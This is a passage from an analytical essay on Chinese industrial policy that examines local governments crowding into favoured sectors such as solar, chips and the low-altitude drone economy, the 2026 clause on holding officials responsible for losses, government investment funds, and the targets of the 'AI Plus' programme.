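Such counts show imitation in plans, but not whether the factories were built or how much the imitation cost. *China's Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2019) comes closer to measuring the cost, using the case of shipbuilding, which the central government chose to support in its plan for 2006–2010 and coastal provinces then rushed to subsidise. The researchers modelled how shipyards decide to enter, invest, produce and close, fitted the model to data on individual yards, and used it to estimate what would have happened without the policy. They found that support more than doubled the entry of new yards and raised China's share of the world market by over 40%, but left the industry fragmented, with many yards idle. Subsidies for production and investment did better than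 subsidies for entry, which the researchers judged wasteful because they attracted small, inefficient yards.

Solar power went through a similar boom in the late 2000s. Cities competed to host panel makers, and then export demand weakened and prices collapsed. In 2012 the city of Xinyu, in Jiangxi province, agreed to use its own budget to repay about 500 million yuan that its largest company, LDK Solar, owed to a trust company. The main Chinese unit of Suntech, in Wuxi, entered bankruptcy the following year. The industry recovered and came to dominate the world market, but then overbuilt again. By 2024 China's factories could make far more panels than the whole world was installing, and the largest producers were again losing money.

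Bloomberg counted about 500 registered Chinese electric-vehicle makers in 2019 and around 100 in 2023. The consultancy AlixPartners expected only 15 of the 129 brands on sale in 2024 to be financially viable by 2030. Some local government investments have paid off. Hefei led a 7-billion-yuan rescue of the carmaker Nio in 2020 and made a large profit when it sold part of its stake. Officials elsewhere looked for similar investments, but most had fewer suppliers and were less successful.

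The starkest failure was in chips. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017 with backing from a city district, planned to invest about 128 billion yuan in advanced chip factories. It pledged its lithography machine to a bank as security for a loan, then ran out of money with the buildings unfinished. The district took over the company, which dismissed its staff in 2021 without having made chips commercially. In October 2020 the NDRC had complained about chip investors with no experience, technology or talent.

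### The case for letting many places try

Defenders of this system can point to China's world lead in solar panels, batteries and electric cars. In the Beijing News interview, the NDRC official cited international figures under which the cost of solar power fell by 89% between 2010 and 2025, and that of onshore wind by 71%. Fierce competition between too many factories was surely part of the reason. Few planners in 2005 could have named the companies that would win. If Beijing had licensed only ten places at the start, it might have picked the wrong ones, and the companies there would have had less need to cut costs.

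The invented example leaves out this benefit because it assumes that extra entrants add nothing, but it can show how large the benefit would have to be. With twenty entrants, the country gains 20 billion yuan. For a hundred entrants to produce the same gain, competition would have to raise the value of each winning cluster from 4 billion to 12 billion yuan, or save consumers an extra 80 billion through lower prices. A benefit that large is conceivable in solar power, because world demand for panels was enormous and producers learned to make each generation more cheaply.

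But panel prices might have fallen even if fewer local governments had paid for the industry's growth. Foreign buyers' subsidies, better technology and scale also lowered costs, and the shipbuilding study suggests that a government can support an industry's growth without paying so many new firms to enter. Much of the benefit of cheap exports also went to customers abroad, while Chinese taxpayers and banks covered the losses. The argument for duplication is even weaker for advanced chips. A single plant costs tens of billions of yuan, and if it is left unfinished, rivals learn little from it and prices don't fall. Duplication is probably easiest to defend where each attempt is cheap and failure comes quickly, which is more often true of drone software than of drone factories.

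Lin, Chen and Fu's theory of new quality productive forces combines an "effective market" with a "capable government", which allows many private experiments without requiring two hundred city governments to fund them.

### The campaign against involution-style competition

Beijing had been trying to restrain this behaviour for two years before the Opinions came out. In March 2024 Xi warned against rushing into new quality productive forces and creating a bubble. That July the Politburo called for action against "involution-style" competition, and in August rules took effect barring local governments from giving selected companies tax breaks or subsidies without a basis in law or the State Council's approval. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles.

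The campaign intensified that summer. Seventeen carmakers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days. For years, they had paid late, which helped finance their price cuts. The Party's top economic commission called for action against disorderly price-cutting and for the orderly closure of outdated plants. From October 2025, a revised competition law also banned online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost.

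Prices responded to the campaign, at least for a time. Polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, rose from roughly 35 yuan a kilogram in mid-2025 to more than 50 that autumn. Industrial producer prices were down 3.6% from a year earlier in June 2025, but only 1.9% in December. By April 2026 Yicai had listed steadier prices among the bright spots of the first quarter. The campaign does not explain all of the improvement, since metal prices rose over the same period and the later figures looked better because they were compared with an already weak year.

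Higher prices are also a doubtful measure of success. Producers can raise them most easily by agreeing to make less, as a cartel does. In January 2026 China's market regulator summoned the solar industry association and leading polysilicon producers and told them not to agree on output or prices. The campaign could make swarming worse if officials raise prices without limiting entry. In the invented example, if a winning cluster is worth 5 billion yuan instead of 4 billion, 50 places can enter before the expected gain disappears, up from 40. If officials bear only 40% of the cost, the number rises from 100 to 125.

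Production in the favoured sectors was still growing fast when the Opinions appeared. Value added in high-tech manufacturing rose by 16.7% in the year to August 2026, against 5.2% for industry as a whole, and output of industrial robots rose by 34.6%, according to Tao and Ma's article. This growth suggests that the campaign had done little to slow expansion in the industries that local governments most want, though it does not prove waste, because customers may want the robots.

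Shen Kaiyan, who heads the economics institute of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, told Jiemian in *新质生产力顶层设计落地，要素配置与区域分工是关键* (2026) that the Opinions' three must-nots draw red lines in advance, whereas the old pattern was to expand first and clean up later. That may prove true for fusion or brain-computer interfaces, where there is still little excess investment. For many other industries, the warning came after cities had already made their choices for the next five years.

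The Opinions add a threat to punish officials, which was absent from the five-year plan and the official commentary of 2024. 人神共奋 considers that threat a "hard constraint" because it attaches the blame to particular people. In the invented example, the threat would raise the share of the cost that an official expects to bear, if officials believe Beijing will carry it out. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC again warned of early signs of trend-following and crowding in future industries.

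## The low-altitude economy as a test case

The low-altitude economy covers civilian flying below about 1,000 metres, or up to 3,000 metres in some cases, according to *低空経済元年を迎えた中国* (2025), a report by the Shanghai office of Japan's Aichi Prefecture. It includes drones, light aircraft, helicopters and eVTOLs (electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft), which companies hope to run as air taxis. It usually also includes the factories, landing sites and control systems that support these flights. Estimates of the industry's size probably depend on how much of this they include. The Aichi report quotes a forecast of about 860 billion yuan for 2025, while Kong's *Taking Off* (2026) cites estimates of more than a trillion yuan for the same year.

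China's leadership named the low-altitude economy a "strategic emerging industry" at its annual economic meeting in December 2023. The premier's work report first mentioned it in 2024, and the 2026 report listed it among the "emerging pillar industries", next to integrated circuits and biomedicine (Xinmin Weekly 新民周刊, 2026). A revised Civil Aviation Law, the first Chinese law to name the low-altitude economy, took effect on 1 July 2026.

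The Opinions are more cautious about the low-altitude economy. In measure 7 the leadership tells officials to "accelerate" eight groups of industries, including robots and aerospace, but not this one. In a separate sentence, it asks for "healthy and orderly" development of the low-altitude economy and commercial space flight, and attaches its safety condition. Du, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed policy documents up to February 2025 in *中国低空经济政策演进及区域差异* and found that governments had moved from stressing safety to giving safety and development equal weight. The Opinions seem to lean back towards safety, though one sentence is weak evidence of a shift.

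### The count of 257 cities

Yicai's research institute arrived at the figure of 257 cities by checking 291 published five-year plan outlines for 2026–2030, all from cities at prefecture level or above. It treated the low-altitude economy and general aviation as one category and looked for it among each city's emerging and future industries. Only 23 cities had included it in their plans for 2021–2025. Qin Xin'an (秦新安, 2026), in *壹快评｜257座城市要搞低空经济，怎么看？*, puts the 257 at 86.5% of all 297 cities at prefecture level or above. They account for 88% of the published outlines.

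The jump from 23 to 257 probably overstates how much has changed in practice. The low-altitude economy was not yet a national priority when cities wrote their earlier plans, so a city with a flying school or a crop-spraying business had little reason to list the sector. The total also counts a city that wants a few inspection drones the same as one that wants an aircraft factory, and it may include cities that have not set aside a budget for either.

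Cities also change their chosen industries quickly. The institute compared both rounds of plans for 285 cities and found that the average city had dropped about eight industries, nearly half its list, and added about eight new ones, so some of the 257 may well drop drones in 2031.

Qin thinks most of these cities are a poor match for the industry because their output and jobs come from more ordinary sectors. Food processing is a leading industry in 149 cities, farming in 145, tourism in 118 and logistics in 101. But farms, tourist sites and delivery companies are among the most likely customers for drones, so the same figures could mean that many cities have good reason to use low-altitude aircraft but much less reason to manufacture them.

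### What a local industry needs

A workable local low-altitude industry needs permission to use the airspace, aircraft that the regulator has certified as safe to fly, landing sites, paying customers and insurance.

Access to airspace has become much easier. Hunan, in central China, became the first province-wide pilot for low-altitude reform in 2020. Operators there used to apply for flights by telephone or fax but can now apply on a mobile phone, and the province's use of its airspace has risen from under 25% to 67%, according to Hunan Daily's *从“飞起来”到“飞成势”* (2026). In May 2026, the share open to small drones without prior approval rose from 43% to 75.5%. Nationally, Xinhua reports that the revised aviation law replaces some flight-by-flight approvals below 300 metres with simple notification. The Fudan University economist Zhang Jun told Xinmin Weekly in March that China still had to settle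 how to manage and allocate airspace.

Air taxis need more certification than small drones. China does not require airworthiness approval for drones under about 25 kilograms, so a delivery company can start with fairly little paperwork. A passenger eVTOL needs a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, and its operator needs a fourth certificate to carry paying passengers. In March 2025, the EH216-S, a pilotless aircraft made by the Guangzhou company EHang, became the first in the world to be covered by all four. *eVTOL适航验证加速 低空经济产业化落地在即* (2026), an item on the investors' news site 中财网, reports that AutoFlight's eVTOL was still in compliance testing in November 2026 and that Volant hoped for a type certificate in 2027.

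Landing sites are the part of the low-altitude economy that governments can supply most easily. They are also the hardest to compare, because totals can count a rooftop parcel pad and an airfield as one site each. Shenzhen had more than 1,200 sites by February 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen operates over 300 low-altitude logistics routes* (2026). Hunan has four "major" ones and aims to have 82 by 2030, including eight airfields with runways. There appears to be no public national count of idle or little-used sites, which makes it much harder to tell useful construction from waste. Xinhua's low-altitude research institute has warned against duplicate construction and idle facilities, without saying how many there are.

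China had about 19,900 companies operating drones in July 2025, and drones flew 24.47 million hours in the first half of that year, according to China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2026). In Hunan, drones made 31.27 million flights in the first ten months of 2026, over 80% more than a year earlier. They flew for 2.04 million hours, so the average flight lasted about four minutes. Hunan plans to have 450,000 aircraft flying 7 million hours a year in 2030, which is under 16 hours each, up from about 11 now. Many of these must be hobby drones that rarely fly, so the number of aircraft is a poor guide to the size of the business.

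Insurance is furthest behind. The NDRC and other ministries want a basic system of compulsory liability insurance for drones by 2027 and a full policy framework only by 2030.

### Air taxis without tickets

EHang said early in 2026 that it would start selling sightseeing flights to the public in March, in Guangzhou and in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. The Hefei site was still not selling tickets in mid-July, when a reporter visited for ifeng's *亿航智能裁员风波背后* (2026). The company said it was working with the regulator on additional safety and operating requirements. In August, only invited customers and journalists could fly. In September, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan Bin 闫斌, 2026) reported that EHang had completed more than 5,000 pilotless flights in Hefei but had not yet started commercial service.

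The operator there, Hey Airlines, is a joint venture between EHang and the city's state-asset agency, so even a busy schedule would be weak evidence of what private customers will pay. Hey Airlines' legal affairs director, Jiang Chuanjin, said that an airworthiness certificate proves only that the aircraft meets its design standards. The company had to work out training, insurance, maintenance and emergency plans with no foreign example to copy.

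EHang's accounts show how far production could exceed demand. It designed the second phase of its factory in Yunfu, Guangdong, to make 1,000 aircraft a year, and began trial production there in late 2025. It delivered 61 EH216 aircraft in the last quarter of that year and four in the first quarter of 2026. Together, these deliveries equal about 13% of what the new phase could make in six months at full capacity. First-quarter revenue was 25.7 million yuan and the net loss was 126.4 million. EHang blamed the New Year holiday and the timing of customers' projects, and kept its full-year revenue forecast of 600 million yuan. By mid-July its shares had fallen about 95% from their 2021 peak.

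Other makers are no further along in carrying passengers. Govy, a subsidiary of the carmaker GAC, has nearly 2,000 orders worth more than 3.3 billion yuan, but these are statements of intent. It expected to finish certification only at the end of 2026.

Safety could delay the business further. China Economic Review's *The low-altitude economy* (2026) describes passenger drones over big cities as always a few years away, and raises the danger of even one falling into a crowd. Hunan's plan sets a ceiling of seven fatal accidents per million hours of low-altitude passenger flight. At that rate, a network of ten-minute flights would average one fatal accident in about 860,000 flights, or one every two years and four months at 1,000 flights a day. Air taxis would probably have to be much safer than this to keep the public's trust.

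### Telling blind investment from useful investment

Hefei has a strong case for building aircraft because its large electric-car industry already makes batteries, motors and control systems close to what an eVTOL needs. The battery maker Gotion is developing cells with EHang, and the carmaker JAC has joined EHang and a state investor to build an aircraft factory. According to Dawan News' *科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026), the city has more than 400 companies in the low-altitude industry, which together earned over 30 billion yuan in revenue in 2025.

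Hefei's passenger network is harder to defend. The city plans more than 30 eVTOL landing points within three years, but its only passenger route is a sightseeing loop. Officials can see from a supply chain that a city can make air taxis, but they can learn very little from it about how many residents would pay to ride in one. The same city can therefore have a sound factory project and a landing-site project planned with little evidence of demand, so it makes more sense to judge each project separately than to approve or reject the city.

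Suppose instead that a city with no aircraft industry pays for one demonstration route between a hospital and a shopping centre. In this invented example, the route costs 2 million yuan a year to run and carries 50 parcels a day, or about 110 yuan a parcel. Customers pay 10 yuan and the city pays the other 100. If the route could carry 500 parcels a day for the same total cost, each parcel would cost about 11 yuan and the city would pay only about 1 yuan of that. The investment is reasonable if the city has evidence of demand for 500 parcels a day. Without that evidence, it is blind investment, even if the budget is small and the drone flies well.

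Drone routes with little traffic may still be useful. Putuo, an island district of Zhoushan on the east coast, has 33 drone routes and about 38 flights a day, barely more than one per route. But drones carry 15% of the catch that leaves the islands, and fish loses value by the hour. Putuo already has cargo that suits drones, which the invented city would still have to find. Xinhua does not report what the routes cost or who pays for them, so it is unclear whether they would survive without public money.

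Shenzhen is the easiest case. Its factories make 70% of China's consumer drones and half of the country's industrial drones, according to Xinhua's *Shenzhen leads China's low-altitude economy development* (2026). The delivery company Meituan has made more than 1.4 million drone deliveries there on over 50 routes. Few other cities have both drone makers and customers on this scale.

Even well-suited cities could still swarm into the same industry. Under its *关于链接长三角加快建设低空经济先进制造业集群的若干措施* (2025), Shanghai wants to become the "world eVTOL capital", with ten leading aircraft makers and a core industry of about 80 billion yuan by 2028. Shanghai, Hefei and Guangzhou all have good engineers and suppliers, but if all three reach full production before enough people want to fly, they will have too many air-taxi factories. Shanghai's newer plan, which Yicai summarised in August 2026, puts work flights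 and public services first and calls for passenger travel to develop only "steadily and cautiously".

### Whether most cities should start now

The best argument for broad early entry is that a place can benefit from drones without making any. In Fangzheng, a rice-growing county in the north-east, each spraying drone covers 20 to 33 hectares a day, at least twenty times what a person can do by hand. Fu Quan, head of the county's farm machinery promotion station, says drones have cut pesticide and fertiliser costs by about 15% per hectare and raised yields by roughly 5% (Yang Xi 杨希, 2026, *How drones are reshaping China's low-altitude economy*). The true effect could be smaller, because Fu's job is to promote such machines and better farmers may have been the first to adopt them. The drones are still clearly useful, and more than 150 now operate in the county.

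Other uses are almost as widespread. An emergency route in Tianjin has cut the delivery time for blood and urgent medicines between districts from an hour to 18 minutes. Economic Daily's *因地制宜拓展城市“向上”空间* (2026) suggests factory inspection for industrial cities, sightseeing for tourist cities, and rescue and supply flights for mountain areas. Hangzhou's Binjiang district put 30 automatic drone stations on existing traffic-light poles, which is presumably far cheaper than building an airfield. If most of the 257 cities are planning projects like these, the count is much less alarming than it looks.

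The case against early entry is strongest for expensive, fixed facilities. Economic Daily points out that cities still lack common standards for the fire protection, fencing and monitoring of landing sites. A city that builds dozens now may have to rebuild them when the rules change. If it waits, it can copy what worked in Shenzhen and hire a spraying or inspection company in the meantime. While waiting, it may build over land or block flight paths that it needs later, but reserving the space costs much less than building the landing sites.

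Companies that sell radar, digital platforms and landing equipment have little reason to recommend patience, because governments pay them when the equipment is installed, whether or not aircraft later use it. Analysts told investors that these suppliers would see results sooner than aircraft makers or operators. A share index of low-altitude companies was down 37.9% for 2026 by late November, but it rose 5.6% in a week as provinces published their building plans, according to 中财网. Jiangsu alone wants 1,000 landing sites with maintenance facilities by 2030.

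Hunan plans to limit this by building a provincial low-altitude control system first and letting only cities with suitable conditions install their own versions. Other cities can use the provincial system. Counties may not build one, but they can still buy drones, hire operators and open routes.

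## Holding officials responsible for losses

### What the clause covers

One long sentence near the end of the Opinions contains the threat to punish officials. In the text released by Xinhua, the Opinions tell leading officials at all levels to hold a "correct view of political achievements", to develop in ways that suit their own area, and not to break the rules by misusing policies in the name of new quality productive forces. If swarming, blind investment "and the like" cause major losses, the Opinions promise to pursue responsibility "seriously".

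An official can break the ban without losing any money, for example by calling a housing scheme a robot park to get cheap industrial land. But the ban covers only misuse that violates an existing rule, so what it prohibits depends on other documents, such as the 2024 rules on tax breaks and subsidies. The threat of punishment requires both rash conduct and a major loss, so it doesn't apply to a mayor whose reckless bet pays off and shouldn't apply to a careful one whose project fails.

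"Leading officials" are the people who head Party committees, governments and departments, in both Beijing ministries and counties. The sentence does not make clear whether the threat also applies to the bankers, fund managers and state-company executives who provide the money.

It also sets no threshold for a major loss, no test for what counts as "blind" and no time limit, and it names no investigating body. In criminal law, a 2012 judicial interpretation let prosecutors treat 300,000 yuan as a major loss in abuse-of-power cases. Almost any failed factory would lose more than that. The drafters presumably meant a much larger sum, but a mayor can't know how much larger. It is also unclear when a loss occurs, because a city can keep a half-empty plant in its accounts at full cost for years.

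Losses from swarming are especially hard to blame on one person. If thirty counties build drone plants and prices collapse, each county's loss depends on what the other twenty-nine did. The first county may have had a sound plan until its neighbours copied it. An investigator would have to decide whether its leaders should have foreseen the copying, and the Opinions offer no guidance on this.

### The rules behind it

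The clause relies on existing rules and creates no new penalty. The Party's disciplinary regulations, as revised in December 2023, already provide for punishing leading officials whose misplaced view of achievements causes "fairly large" losses. Penalties range from a warning to expulsion and are heavier for vanity projects. That threshold sounds lower than the "major" losses in the Opinions, so on paper the Party could already punish everything the clause covers. The clause mainly makes clear that losses on robots and fusion are not exempt.

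A State Council regulation in force since September 2019 sets procedures for major government decisions, including large public construction projects. The procedures include expert review, risk assessment, a legality check and collective discussion. If officials break these rules and the decision goes badly wrong, they remain responsible for life, even after they have changed posts or retired. Anyone who objected at the meeting bears less responsibility or none. The regulation also punishes officials who cause major losses by repeatedly delaying a decision they should have made.

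Auditors examine the economic decisions of chief officials during their terms or when they leave office. They can report a loss and refer the case, but the Party's inspectors decide on discipline, and prosecutors and courts handle crimes. An audit does not always stop the damage. The Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection described one such case in a notice that Xinhua carried on 15 June 2026. Liu Xuewu, general manager of a state transport company in Inner Mongolia, had subsidiaries make loans disguised as coal trades, and continued after auditors had explicitly objected.

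By October, officials knew the phrase "correct view of political achievements" well. Xi had urged them for years to hold such a view, and the Party ran a nationwide campaign on it from late February to July 2026. Xinhua's *CPC launches education campaign to promote sound performance mindset* (2026) reports that the campaign concentrated on leaders at county level and above, particularly the top official in each place. During the campaign, the discipline commission issued a separate notice on stricter accountability.

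A blog essay on the campaign, *The Problem With Assessment is the Standard Against Which it is Measured* (2026), calls assessment "both a tool and a weapon". It can help an organisation reach its goals, or it can let administrators bend the rules and use their subordinates for their own ends. The undefined terms in the Opinions add to this danger, because a provincial leader could call a rival's failed project blind and excuse an ally's as bad luck.

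### Recent punishments

On 18 June 2026 the Supreme People's Court published four model cases of official misconduct, including that of Cao Jiongfang, Party secretary of Xiangtan, in Hunan, from 2016 to 2021. According to Jiemian's *市委书记滥用职权违规新增举债435亿，致33个工程烂尾* (2026), he pushed through large projects to get quick results, despite official warnings about the city's debt and objections from colleagues. The city took on 43.5 billion yuan of irregular new debt and ended up with 33 unfinished projects.

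A court in Changsha sentenced Cao to four and a half years for abuse of power and eleven and a half for taking bribes worth about 25 million yuan. It combined these into a thirteen-year term and fined him 2 million yuan, so the abuse of power added only eighteen months to the bribery sentence. The 43.5 billion yuan is the amount the city borrowed, not the amount it lost. The court described the schemes only as large construction projects, not as technology ventures.

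The case of Long Yong, one of the five officials in the discipline commission's notice of 15 June, is much closer to the Opinions. Long ran a district of Panzhihua, in Sichuan, between 2013 and 2021, first as its government head and then as Party secretary. Long chose to build industrial clusters in vanadium-titanium casting, new materials and rehabilitation devices, and handed out large subsidies. Some production lines stopped as soon as they were finished because they did not comply with national policy. Long also led dozens of events to attract investors, who signed agreements worth billions of yuan, but less than 7% of that investment materialised.

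Panzhihua sits on some of the world's largest deposits of vanadium-titanium ore, so two of the three clusters closely matched local resources. The commission faulted Long for making the decision without field research or expert review and with too little attention to colleagues' views. These criticisms are probably the best available guide to what "blind" means in practice. The case also shows that a place can waste money on an industry even when it has the right minerals for it.

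The other cases concerned demolition and an illegal flower park, polluting chemical plants, a riverside park, and Liu's disguised lending. The Party expelled all five officials and sent their cases to prosecutors. On 28 June, in a second notice carried by Xinhua, the commission and the campaign's central task force criticised the city of Nanning, a new district of Jiuquan and Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district.

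These cases are weak evidence of what would happen to an honest official whose project failed. Cao took bribes, and the commission said the other five had committed other serious violations, so none of the six was punished only for a failed project. Punishment was also slow. Long and two of the others had been promoted by the time the Party acted against them, one to deputy head of a provincial department and two to deputy mayor. An ambitious official could conclude that any punishment would come long after promotion.

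Nobody appears to have been publicly punished under the clause by early December 2026, but only two months had passed, and most projects that officials approve now would take years to fail.

### The October press conference and hydrogen

So far the NDRC has focused on prevention. At the press conference on 20 October, NDRC official Ren Zhongbao quoted the accountability clause. He said this meant central and local bodies must make a thorough case for a project before starting it, to avoid blind investment and wasted money, according to China National Radio's *国家发展改革委：发展新质生产力坚决避免“一哄而上”* (2026).

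Investigators can later use a feasibility study to compare the customers a city expected with those it had evidence for. But mayors who want a plant can hire a consultant to write a favourable study, then cite it in their own defence. Ren did not say who should write these studies or who could reject a project because of one.

Ren announced that provinces will control city and county plans for future and emerging pillar industries, and the NDRC is to align national and provincial plans for the same sectors. Most cities have already published their general outlines for 2026–2030, including the 257 that list the low-altitude economy. But Ren was referring to the more detailed plans for individual industries, so provinces still have a chance to stop some cities from turning a mention in an outline into a building programme.

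On subsidies, Ren called the ban on misusing policy a bottom line that the government had to hold. Local governments must follow the rules for a single national market and not cross Beijing's red lines on involution-style competition and "malign" efforts to attract investors. It is much easier to check whether a city has broken these rules than whether its investment was "blind". An unlawful tax refund appears in a contract or tax record the day the city grants it, while a foolish investment may take five years to identify. The ban may therefore be more useful than the threat that follows it.

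Hydrogen was Ren's example of a sector that needed restraint. Under its scheme for placing major projects, the NDRC is to weigh national strategic needs, the maturity of the technology, and whether a place has the resources to support the project. The scheme is meant to steer local governments towards different roles, such as research on key technologies, trial production with renewable power, or finding new uses for hydrogen. *China Moves to Rein In Its Booming Hydrogen Industry* (Paraskova, 2026) presents the scheme as an attempt to avoid the overcapacity that China already has in solar equipment and is starting to see in batteries.

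Four months earlier, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration had issued an energy plan that calls for faster hydrogen development and sets a target of 2 million tonnes a year from renewable power by 2030, as 每日经济新闻's *两部门：2030年可再生能源制氢规模达到200万吨* (2026) reports. China's capacity had passed 1 million tonnes by the end of March. Measure 8 of the Opinions also lists hydrogen as a future industry.

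The target and the restraint can be consistent, because Beijing may want more hydrogen but fewer factories making electrolysers, the machines that split water with electricity. But Ren did not name the overheated parts of the industry or give a date for the scheme. A county leader who approved a hydrogen project that summer was following a national target. If the project fails, an investigator will have to decide whether it was part of the growth Beijing asked for or part of the excess.

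### When a project honestly fails

Many local technology investments go through government investment funds, which governments set up with budget money, alone or with outside partners, to buy stakes in companies. In *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (Yang Wanyu 杨皖玉, 2025), He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, says there were more than 2,000 such funds in mid-2024, managing about 4.5 trillion yuan. He Jie also complains that many invest in the same fields and attract too little private money.

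Measure 16 of the Opinions asks these funds to play a larger guiding role and calls for more "patient capital". This is money that investors put into young, small technology companies and leave there for many years. Most such companies fail, as in this invented fund of ten projects, each costing 100 million yuan:

| Outcome | Projects | Invested (million yuan) | Returned (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
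| Total failure | 7 | 700 | 0 |
| Break-even | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Success | 1 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Whole fund | 10 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The fund gains 400 million yuan, although seven of its ten projects are total losses. If it takes twelve years to get the money back, the return is a modest one of under 3% a year. Failures also tend to come early and successes late, so an investigator who arrived in year five might find 700 million yuan lost and no profit.

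If the Party punished officials for each failed project, the officials would be better off choosing ten safe companies that each return 102 million yuan. None would fail, but the fund would gain 20 million yuan instead of 400 million.

Judging the fund as a whole is fairer, but managers are still punished for bad luck. Suppose every project has a 70% chance of failing, a 20% chance of breaking even and a 10% chance of the big success. Such a fund gains 400 million yuan on average, but there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of its ten projects succeeds. Funds without a success lose some 780 million yuan on average, even though their managers chose as well as the others. To separate bad luck from bad judgement, investigators have to ask what people knew when they invested.

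National rules from January 2025 partly address this. The General Office of the State Council (2025) wants assessors to tolerate normal investment risks and not to judge a fund simply by the profit or loss of one project or one year. It encourages procedures that free people from liability if they were diligent and followed the rules. Fund employees who neglect their duties, abuse their powers or take bribes still face discipline or prosecution. Because the rules only encourage these exemptions, an official's protection depends on whether the local government has written a procedure and whether inspectors respect it.

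The same rules are also meant to prevent duplication. Governments may not set up a fund to lure companies, or finance a fund with unlawful borrowing, and counties need a higher government's approval for a new fund. In December 2025, ministries added trial rules, according to Zhang and Zhang (2026), *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段*, a commentary from the rating agency Dagong. Those rules, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, require each fund to state its fields of investment at the start and to choose industries that the national catalogues encourage, though they allow provincial specialities. If hundreds of funds pick from the same catalogues, the rules could produce some of the duplication they are supposed to prevent.

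Some local governments let state-backed funds invest for the long term. Xiamen's 2025 measures let funds that back young companies run for up to twelve years, with the state providing up to 70% of the money. Managers can decide quickly on investments below 5 million yuan. In its 2025 rules for provincial funds, the Fujian finance department tells government departments generally to stay out of investment decisions and not to name projects, so an official who follows the rules hasn't chosen the projects that lose money. But the Opinions don't say whether launching a whole fund in a crowded industry could itself count as blind investment.

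The arithmetic of the invented fund justifies excusing only some kinds of failure. It depends on one success that can pay for many losses, and a half-empty computing centre or an unused landing site will never return twelve times its cost. It also works only if the projects succeed or fail independently. If all ten companies make the same fashionable product, one collapse in prices can ruin them all. And the 2025 rules protect investments by funds, not free land, a factory that a city builds for itself, or subsidies like those Long handed out.

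Outside the funds, an honest official can appeal to the "three distinctions" that Xi drew in 2016. These separate deliberate violations and self-dealing from mistakes made through inexperience, in experiments where no clear rule exists yet, or in an honest attempt at development. The Opinions neither mention these distinctions nor promise to tolerate failure. Measure 8 comes closest, calling for a way to share the risks of investing in future industries.

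### Deterrence, inaction and concealment

The argument for threatening local leaders with lifelong responsibility is that they spend other people's money and have often left by the time a project fails, so the threat gives them a reason to care about what happens afterwards. In several of the 2026 cases, officials also did not need to predict an industry's future. Cao had debt warnings and objections from colleagues, and Liu had an audit, so a credible threat only had to make them heed what they had already been told.

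The objection is stronger for venture investment, which offers fewer such warnings. 人神共奋 points out that officials could come to read the threat as a rule that whoever acts takes the blame, and then nobody would dare to invest. The writer thinks the larger role that the Opinions give private companies in research would help offset this. That may help with laboratories, but young companies depend heavily on the state for capital. Yang Wanyu reports that, as of mid-2024, institutions that the state controls or partly owns accounted for more than 80% of the capital committed to China's private-equity and venture funds. If officials become afraid to invest, private money may not be enough to replace what they withhold.

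Xi seems to worry about this too. In a commentary published the day the Opinions came out, Xinhua quotes him warning against crowds that rush into an industry and then scatter. The Party has dealt with timid officials before. In 2018, several years into its anti-corruption drive, it issued guidance to encourage officials to act and to tolerate their honest mistakes, which suggests that accountability had made some of them reluctant to act.

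Hiding a loss may cost even more than doing nothing about it. Suppose closing a failing plant now would cost a city 200 million yuan. Its leaders fear an investigation, so they arrange new loans and have a city-owned company buy the unsold goods, which adds 50 million yuan a year to the loss. After four years, the loss has doubled to 400 million yuan and the leaders have left their posts. Penalties that grow with the final loss should discourage this, but only if officials expect that they could still be punished when the loss is discovered.

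Officials would hide fewer failures if those who reported them early and closed the project were treated more leniently, but the Opinions contain no such provision. In its June notice, the discipline commission told inspectors to remind and correct officials when problems first appear, and to reserve fast, harsh punishment for violations with serious consequences. An official who reports a failure early might therefore be treated more leniently, but the notice doesn't guarantee it.

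Officials can also protect themselves with paperwork. City officials who want a robot plant can cite the industry's inclusion in measure 7, commission a feasibility study, and get the province to approve their plan. These steps might expose a bad idea, but they also spread responsibility. If the plant fails, investigators may find that everyone followed the procedure and that no single person was responsible for the decision.

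## The "AI Plus" programme

The AI Plus programme behind measure 10 contains a national target that a mayor could cite to defend an AI project, whereas the Opinions contain none. The State Council (2025) set out the programme in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, released on 26 August 2025 (hereafter "the 2025 programme"). The State Council wants AI to spread in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

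The industrial field runs from product design to farm drones. The livelihoods field covers teaching, diagnosis and care for the elderly, and the governance field covers disaster warning and public tenders. Global cooperation differs from the other fields because it concerns open-source sharing and international rules more than any particular use of AI. Eight further items cover what all the fields need, such as better models, data, computing power, skilled people and security.

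Under the State Council's programme, ministries write plans for their sectors, cities copy the goals and offer subsidies, and companies decide whether to buy AI. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation intelligent devices and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its 2035 goal, which has no figure attached, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

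### What a 70% rate could mean

The State Council did not say what the 70% is a percentage of. *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (Fan, 2025) repeats the rates in English without explaining them. *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (Chongqing city government, 2026) adopts the 90% rate as the city's goal for 2030. Its wording covers devices, agents "and other" applications, which makes it even less clear what the rate measures.

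China could meet the target by one measure and miss it by another. In a hypothetical country, people own 100 million phones and replace a quarter of them each year. AI phones made up 80% of sales this year, 40% last year and 10% the year before. The country also has 100 companies with 200 workers each. Seventy-five of the companies have bought an AI agent, and at each of those, ten workers use it every week.

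| Possible measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| New phones that are AI phones | 20 of 25 million | 80% |
| Phones in use that are AI phones | 32.5 of 100 million | 32.5% |
| Companies that have an agent | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| Workers who use an agent weekly | 750 of 20,000 | 3.75% |

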